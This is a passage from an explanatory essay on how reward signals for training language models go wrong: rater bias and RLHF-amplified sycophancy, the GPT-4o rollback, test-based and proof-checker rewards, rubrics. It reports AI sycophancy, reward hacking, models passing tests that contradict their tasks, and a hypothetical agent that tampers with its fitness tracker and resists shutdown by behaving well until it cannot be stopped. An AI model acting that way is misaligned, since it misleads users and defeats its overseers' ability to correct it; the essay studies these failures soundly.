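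The models were small and are now long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The reading task's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore measures how much hurried readers' answers differ from those of unhurried readers, and it could not have detected a mistake that the unhurried readers shared.

### How a preference for agreement grows

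The best-studied shared error is a preference for replies that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and let $\beta$ measure how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. In an idealised version of RLHF, the change in the rate of agreement is

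$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the right-hand side uses the model's replies before training. Agreement increases if agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards. When $\beta$ is small, it is enough to check whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

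For example, suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies score 1 point more than correcting ones, so about 73% of raters prefer agreement. Training raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 40% with $\beta = 1$, to 65% with $\beta = 2$, and to 83% with $\beta = 3$. A moderate bias in the raters can thus become a strong bias in the model. But if the model never endorsed the belief before training, the rate would stay at zero.

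Counting how often raters prefer agreement does not always show the direction of the bias, because the reward model works with log-odds. Suppose agreement wins 60% of votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds are then $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction.

To measure how often reward models score sycophancy above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and picking from more replies increased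 it further. On the rest, the same procedure made the model more truthful, so developers need to know where rewarding approval helps and where it doesn't.

If developers know the direction of a bias, they can correct for it, as we might subtract two degrees from a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone first has to know which beliefs are false. A detector of agreement may also have faults that training can exploit.

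### How large is the bias?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how much each reply validated the user's claims, and compared how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

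Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is not a fault. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favour agreement in general.

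*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, because it comes from asking people which of two replies is better. More data indeed can't remove it, for the same reason that more raters can't remove $b$. But in these figures the bias varies so much between datasets of comparisons that its size must also depend on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge.

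Measurements of sycophancy in finished models are less consistent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and notes that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Some measures may count good manners as sycophancy. When *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded human comments to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions, they scored as more sycophantic. People also don't reward every kind of flattery. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they viewed an excited tone favourably but not an obsequious one.

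In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions about things like investing or sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a version designed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary chatbot was already flattering, so existing models may give users as much agreement as they want.

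### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was the company's early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed only the new reward.

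Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of those the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial and the new reward both measured whether people liked the replies, so the trial could not provide much independent confirmation. If users tend to approve of flattery, both measures will be wrong in the same direction. The expert testers used other criteria, including OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number alone would justify.

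### Experts, time and tools

Expert raters remove errors that come from ignorance. A doctor, for example, is unlikely to recommend antibiotics for a cold. But experts share the assumptions of their field, as complexity theorists did about 3SUM. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more recent example. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Instead, it pulled people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations on average, even though it gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it.

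More time reduces raters' slips and lets them check a claim against its source, but it does not help with an argument whose flaw they would never find. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward model trained on untimed judgments led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors. This shows that removing time limits for the raters who supply the training judgments is not enough to prevent such errors. It does not show that unhurried people are easily fooled, since the reward model may have learned their judgments badly and the final evaluators had only three minutes.

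Full logs and program tests can let raters see errors they would otherwise miss. A complete log would solve the problem in the CUDA example. But a test catches only the faults somebody thought to test for, which is how wrong programs passed the students' checks. Developers can also have a second model criticise the output or debate the first model.

Replacing human raters with a model saves labour and removes fatigue, but the model can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language-model judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. They had selected values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

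### Rating advice after following it

Raters often have to guess what will happen if someone follows a piece of advice, and the advice itself can influence the guess. For example, a sales assistant who exaggerates makes customers more satisfied until they see the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback in hindsight. Before the rater gives a score, a model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out. The simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence about the product, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more attractively.

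Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of human raters during training. They then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, who had to find products that met certain requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. A purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price, if the product met the requirement, and −1 if it didn't. Buying nothing scored 0.

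| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction hardly distinguishes the two assistants, although one of them led people to choices that were worse on average than buying nothing.

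Hindsight removes errors that come from a false forecast if the outcome arrives soon and is easy to interpret. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to establish. But someone who takes antibiotics for a cold will usually feel better within a week or so, because colds go away by themselves, and may then rate the bad advice even more highly. People in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not use their second rating to penalise an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. If the simulator is wrong about how some choices turn out, training can still lead the assistant to recommend them.

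Memory is also unreliable. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes a day at a theme park in which queuing takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what the visitor remembers. Asking the visitor to rate the day afterwards avoids errors in forecasting, but the rating then reflects their distorted memory of it.

### The driver behind the video

A rater can see everything in a clip correctly and still misjudge what the policy should learn from it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for one that sometimes swerves.

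They tested whether such beliefs affect people's preferences. Some participants watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. All then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 participants in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

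These beliefs affected training in a simulation where an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. A simulated rater chose between paths on the assumption that the agent would make a certain proportion of its moves at random. An agent that made no random moves scored 7.92 on average after training with a rater who knew this, but 1.71 with a rater who expected 30% of its moves to be random. Overestimating the agent's skill also lowered the score. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four skill levels.

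Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the current policy does before asking for preferences, and updating the examples as training goes on. This corrects raters' beliefs about the agent but does not help them notice a danger they would otherwise miss in the clip. The examples also have to be representative, because a company could use the same method to shift raters' preferences by showing them only the good drives.

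## Rewards computed by tests, proofs and measured outcomes

Even with better raters, fuller logs and later ratings, the reward depends on a person's judgment of the output. For some tasks, developers can replace that judgment with an external check, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

Rewards computed by tests and proof checkers can avoid errors that raters make. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had to judge code that was hard to read, but a computer can run it as easily as readable code. A hundred raters will all make the same mistake if the log they see doesn't show that CUDA failed to install, but a script that tries to use CUDA will show whether the installation worked. A proof checker would have accepted the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis even when nearly every expert believed the hypothesis.

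Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains the advantage by the routes through which facts can correct an output. A model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code has a live route, because a fault in the function can change what the model produces next. If the model writes the function in one go, it can draw only on what it learned from its training text, even if it happens to get the function right. Reynolds predicts that feedback from people's preferences will make replies suit a conversation before it makes them more responsive to the facts, and proposes experiments to test this.

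### DeepSeek's two rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made such rewards prominent. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards computed by fixed rules. An accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or whether a program passed a set of tests. A format reward depended on whether the model separated its reasoning from its answer in the required way. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage because it expected R1-Zero to learn to exploit the reward model's errors over a long training run. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

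The learning method was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, the variant of the policy gradient that compares several answers to one question. For answer $i$ out of $G$, the calculation is:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, takes the place of the raw reward in the policy gradient. Suppose a model gives four answers to the question of what the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to:

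| Answer | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,050 | Makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101 | 1 | +1 |
| 5,050 | Halves 100 × 100, then adds 50 "to be safe" | 1 | +1 |
| 5,000 | Makes 50 pairs and takes each to be 100 | 0 | −1 |
| 4,950 | Forgets to include 100 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely by the same amount. The second answer gets the same reward as the first because the rule checks only the final number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists such false positives as the main weakness of rewarding outcomes. Developers can score each step instead, but step labels are expensive, and it is often hard to say what makes an intermediate step correct.

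If all four answers had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. If only one answer in a group of $G$ passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. Training therefore reinforces a passing answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group, as can happen on a hard question, whether or not it deserved to pass.

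DeepSeek still used preferences to train the finished R1, which also had to write and hold conversations. It added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them tended to produce reward hacking.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it computes | Who chose it | Where it can depart from $S$ |
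|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules | The designers of the proof system, and whoever wrote the formal statement | The statement may not mean what its author intended |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected results on certain inputs | Usually the programmers who maintain the code | Other inputs may reveal faults, or the tests may demand details that nobody asked for |
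| Reference answer | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | Whoever wrote the question | The stored answer may be wrong, or bad reasoning may reach it |
| Resolved forecast | How close a stated probability came to what happened | Whoever worded the question and named the source that settles it | One outcome is weak evidence about one forecast, and the wording may miss the event that people care about |
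| Physical measurement | A reading from an instrument | Whoever picked the quantity and the instrument | The instrument may drift, or the quantity may be a poor stand-in for the goal |

Forecasts show how a check can be unreliable on each output and still be a good guide overall. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain. Stating her real estimate gives the lowest expected penalty, although on a dry day she does worse than a colleague who guessed 10%. Over thousands of forecasts this luck averages out, as raters' individual slips do. A wrong reference answer is more like an error that all the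 raters share, because it is wrong in the same way every time training returns to the question.

Measurements also need to be checked. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a laboratory with a calibrated assay, whose logs and standards could expose a mistake, and a model that produces the number because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's number depends on how much lead is in the sample. If the laboratory stopped calibrating its instruments, a reward based on its readings would gradually lose this dependence, and nothing in the training data would show it.

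### When correct answers are rare

Small error rates matter most when a model hardly ever succeeds. Suppose 1% of its attempts at some hard problems are correct, and a check passes all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass. Another 198 are wrong and pass as well. The chance that a rewarded output is correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

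On problems that the model solves 1% of the time, the check gives the right verdict on 98% of attempts, yet two thirds of the rewards go to wrong outputs. If training increased all passing outputs in equal proportion until the model produced nothing else, the model would always pass but be right only about a third of the time. On problems that the model solves half the time, 98% of the outputs rewarded by the same check would be correct. For 90% of rewarded outputs to be correct at a 1% success rate, the check could pass only about one in 900 wrong attempts.

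Training will not usually keep the proportions equal. A wrong answer that passes by coincidence is hard to repeat, but a policy can learn to exploit a weakness in the tests, and the same exploit may work on many problems.

Rejecting correct outputs also does damage. If the check also failed half of the correct attempts, only 50 of the 248 rewarded outputs would be correct, or about 20%, and the policy would learn to avoid some correct solutions. On hard problems, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones both lower the share of rewarded outputs that are correct.

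### Faulty tests and faulty answer keys

Both kinds of error are common in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Many tests rejected working programs, for example because the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned. The share of flawed problems is probably lower in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had failed. But developers who train a policy on problems like these partly reward it for guessing function names.

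Reference answers in physics have proved just as fallible. The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a Yale-led team re-examined 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. After the team removed or repaired faulty questions, one model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94.4%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the second covers only the 54 problems the team kept, with four attempts at each.

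Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a similar case. Suvrat Raju and a colleague asked physicists for unpublished results that would take a leading researcher about a day to derive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the human answers on nearly 90% of the 50 problems. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it attributed most of the mismatches to errors in those solutions. It had in fact answered 49 problems correctly. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas, admitted writing one of the faulty solutions.

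These contributors were experts who had plenty of time and chose their own problems. A reference answer is a rater's judgment recorded in advance, so rewarding agreement with it still relies on a rater. The policy can't influence that judgment, but the rater can still be wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests that contradict the task description. No solution that follows the description can pass, so the ideal rate is zero. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and stronger models generally had higher rates than weaker ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the result shows that a pass can be weak evidence of a correct solution when a capable model treats passing as the goal.

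Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, because tests miss some faults, such as code that works but that nobody could maintain. This makes $V$ the measure again, though the verdict is now that of someone who would have to maintain the code.

### Rewarding at random

Even when the check is sound, a rise in the model's score during training doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues showed why in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with several different rewards and measured the change in its score on 500 competition problems.

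| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong reference answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain. Shao and colleagues think that training strengthened the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning by writing code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Random rewards could have this effect because GRPO limits how much one update can change an output's probability, which tends to favour outputs that were already likely.

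The same spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so correct rewards are not redundant in general. But to measure how much a model learned from the check, researchers should repeat the run with random rewards. By that comparison, the check contributed 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain in this experiment. A rise like R1-Zero's shows that training improved the model's answers, but it cannot by itself show how much of the improvement came from information about correctness.

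### The statement and the proof

Proof checkers come closest to an error-free reward. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes this kind of mathematics as an environment for reinforcement learning, with the compiler as "an incorruptible referee".

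However, the guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) points out that a statement may pass because it rests on a condition that nothing satisfies, or because it is weaker than the conjecture it is meant to express. For example, "Every odd number divisible by 4 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because no odd number is divisible by 4. Small conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

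Software can catch some of these problems. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add their own axioms, so a developer has to check that a finished proof relies on neither. For the Poincaré conjecture, a tool called Comparator checked that the proof used only permitted axioms and that its statement matched the intended formal one. A second, independent kernel rechecked the proofs.

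A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the informal idea it is meant to express. The calibration study therefore had one model translate the Lean statements literally back into English and another look for differences from the original conjecture. The second model is still a rater, but it judges only a statement rather than a whole proof.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a partly formalised result and notes that Lean offers no way to check that the formal and written proofs correspond. The formalisation also assumes results from earlier papers, so Lean's check establishes the theorem only if those results are true. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with both a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium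 Prize Problem*, and a Lean formalisation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does express a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A reward for the Lean file would have been deserved, but it would have been no evidence that the paper's argument was sound.

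### The Yang–Mills review

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's proof does not cover the mass gap. According to the announcement, quoted by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model produced a written proof on 9 September. OpenAI waited until the Lean version was complete on 16 October because the work was so long and complex.

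A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Referees would normally need to understand a paper's proof, but here the kernel had already checked every step. The committee had to judge whether the theorem was really about Yang–Mills theory, because the kernel could not.

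That question was unusually hard. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official statement of the problem, Jaffe and Witten write that nobody yet has a precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions. They ask for a theory that satisfies axioms at least as strong as two published sets and agrees at short distances with certain predictions "as described in textbooks". Anyone who formalises the problem has to turn requirements like these into exact definitions.

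The main dispute comes from a footnote by Jaffe and Witten. Mathematicians try to construct the theory as the limit of a series of approximations, such as finer and finer grids in larger and larger volumes. A "compactness" argument shows that some of the approximations settle down to a limit, but not that they all settle down to the same one. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, for example, every second term is 1 and the rest are −1. The footnote excludes existence proofs of this weak kind unless they also show by other means that the limit has further properties, such as having a mass gap and satisfying the axioms.

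In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that OpenAI proved exactly what the footnote excludes, because it established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that the proof does not settle whether the limit is unique. But the footnote allows an exception, and the disagreement is about which properties of the limit are enough to meet it. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem with Edward Witten, sat on the committee that accepted the proof as the first half of a solution. His judgment is good evidence of what the problem was meant to require, although he could still misread the published wording, as anyone could.

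Everyone in this dispute can accept all million lines of the Lean proof. Woit and the committee differ only on whether the formal theorem is the one the problem asked for, so a reward computed by Lean would have been 1 whichever of them is right. Formalisation reduces what people have to judge here, but it does not remove the need for judgment. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit complains that the committee's assessments mostly just check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims made in ordinary language, but if Lean's kernel is sound, that agreement is the part that still needed checking.

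### Steps on a paint shaker

Few fields have checks as exact as those in mathematics and programming. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes extending the approach to ordinary life by having agents learn from "grounded" signals such as costs, exam results, health measurements and energy use. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam result for one learning Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would help to adjust the network over time. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

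A grounded signal records an outcome that raters would have to guess, but it can still be a poor measure of the goal. A step count, for example, records what a tracker detected, not how fit the wearer is. Silver and Sutton's list of signals also includes "likes", which are ratings.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents of this kind will become very capable, but says Silver and Sutton have not shown how to steer them. An agent with the fitness reward could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or drug her to make her sleep longer. It could also force her to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off.

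Silver and Sutton could answer that no user would be satisfied with the paint shaker, so users' feedback would soon correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that developers can train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again, and that this will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent would then treat being switched off or altered as an obstacle, and might behave well until nobody could stop it.

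User satisfaction also has the same problems as ratings. It would reveal a trick only if the user noticed it. The shoppers who bought the wrong television were satisfied until they learned what they had bought, and a user who wrongly believes she is getting fitter may be just as satisfied.

The main question is whether people will keep noticing bad rewards in time to fix them. Byrnes bases his answer on an argument about what capable planners would do, not on an experiment, and he limits it to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks current language models get much of their behaviour from human writing, so when one seems kind, that is some evidence that it is. He also argues that an agent may acquire aims that differ from its reward, which would be a problem even if the reward were perfect.

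### Endorsing a rule in advance

People chose Lean's rules, wrote the unit tests and decided to use a step count as a measure of fitness. A defender of the community view can therefore argue that these rewards still record endorsement, which developers have only moved to an earlier stage.

People do choose the criterion, but endorsing a criterion is different from endorsing each output that meets it. Complexity theorists accepted the rules of proof long before October 2026. That committed them to accepting whatever the rules might establish, including that the 3SUM hypothesis is false, though nearly all of them believed the hypothesis. So a reward based entirely on a criterion that people chose can still differ from their verdict on a particular output.

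During training, a policy can learn to make its outputs more persuasive to a rater, but persuasiveness doesn't affect the result of a fixed test. However, a fixed test that passes a bad program will pass it every time, whereas a rater who sees something strange may look again. Developers who rely on a fixed criterion therefore need to find its faults before the policy learns to exploit them.

People can agree on a criterion in advance and still disagree about what it requires. Kusch would probably point to Jaffe and Witten's footnote, which they wrote long before anyone had a proof to test it on, and which experts now read in different ways. Lean prevents such disagreement over the steps of a proof because its kernel applies the rules mechanically, but someone must first translate the criterion's ordinary words into Lean, and people can read those words differently.

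People may also change a criterion after seeing the outputs. A developer who deletes every test that her favourite model fails is rewarding the outputs she already approves of, even though a program still computes the score. Correcting the answers to Raju's physics problems does not have this flaw, provided that the physicists redo the calculations rather than simply accept the model's answers.

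## Rewarding work that no external check can grade

Developers can't write a test suite for a philosophy essay, or for most other writing, most advice or the choice between two research projects. A program can check parts of such work, such as whether quotations are accurate, and a logician can formalise an argument to see whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But somebody still has to judge whether the premises are true, whether the advice suits the person who asked, and whether the essay is any good.

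For some of this work, endorsement may be the right target. In April 2026 Anthropic described its model Opus 4.7 as more "tasteful" at professional tasks such as making slides. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), the company meant that outputs came closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". That is a sensible goal for slides, because a slide needs little beyond the admiration of experienced designers and their audiences. It is riskier for research, where experienced practitioners mistakenly believed that 3SUM needed quadratic time.

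### A checklist for each question

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and a second model judge the answers against them. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

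Consider again the woman whose job gives her life meaning but is ruining her health. An invented rubric for her question might give these scores:

| Item | Weight | "Stay, but cut your hours" | "Leave" | "Follow your heart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk to her health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Considers what she would lose by leaving | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions money | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
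| Avoids guessing at a diagnosis | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The rubric separates the two careful replies from the careless one, but it provides no basis for choosing between staying and leaving. An item such as "Recommends leaving" would break the tie, but whoever added it would be answering her question for her.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

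| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparing the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Breaking the judgment into parts helped. But for model-written rubrics, a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model added almost 4 points to the score. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole list of criteria before giving a single rating out of 10, so an overall impression still determined the reward. The test was also graded with a rubric, so a higher score shows that the answers contained more of what physicians wanted, not that patients would have recovered sooner. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, provides better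 evidence. Rubric training beat plain ratings on it by up to 7% in relative terms.

Rubrics can also improve rewards for work that does have an external check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right. Such a rubric could catch the student who halves 100 × 100 and adds 50 "to be safe". Someone still has to decide whether a new rubric is better than the old one, as with Grietzer's proposal that experts keep refining a reward model.

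### Carrying competence over from mathematics

Developers can also reward only checkable tasks and hope that the improvement carries over to other tasks. A model that learns to look for counterexamples in mathematics might look for them in ethics too. This is possible because training changes parameters that the model uses for everything it writes, including essays, even if no essay was rewarded.

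DeepSeek published R1's scores after each stage of training, which give some idea of how far training on checkable problems improves other work. One stage rewarded reasoning problems such as mathematics and programming. After it, R1's score rose from 50.1% to 55.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies to general requests, but fell from 77.0% to 73.2% on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests. The final stage, which added rewards from models trained on preferences, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. Rewarding approval therefore raised approval much more than rewarding correct answers did. These scores don't establish whether the replies got better, because both tests measure a judge's approval. Even if training never used endorsement, checking whether the competence carried over to essays does, because someone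 has to read them and judge their quality.

Impressions of newer models suggest that transfer is uneven. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Neither result isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks, which would require comparing two copies of one model, only one of which received that training.

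### Labels that predict one another

Before any rater scores its outputs, a language model has read a great deal about truth, kindness and good prose. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw on this knowledge without giving the model any correct labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

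$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. $I$ counts logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to one question as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Conflicts matter because labelling everything "true" would make the labels very easy to predict. Take three claims, "7 × 8 = 56", "7 × 8 = 54" and "6 × 9 = 54", with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 1$:

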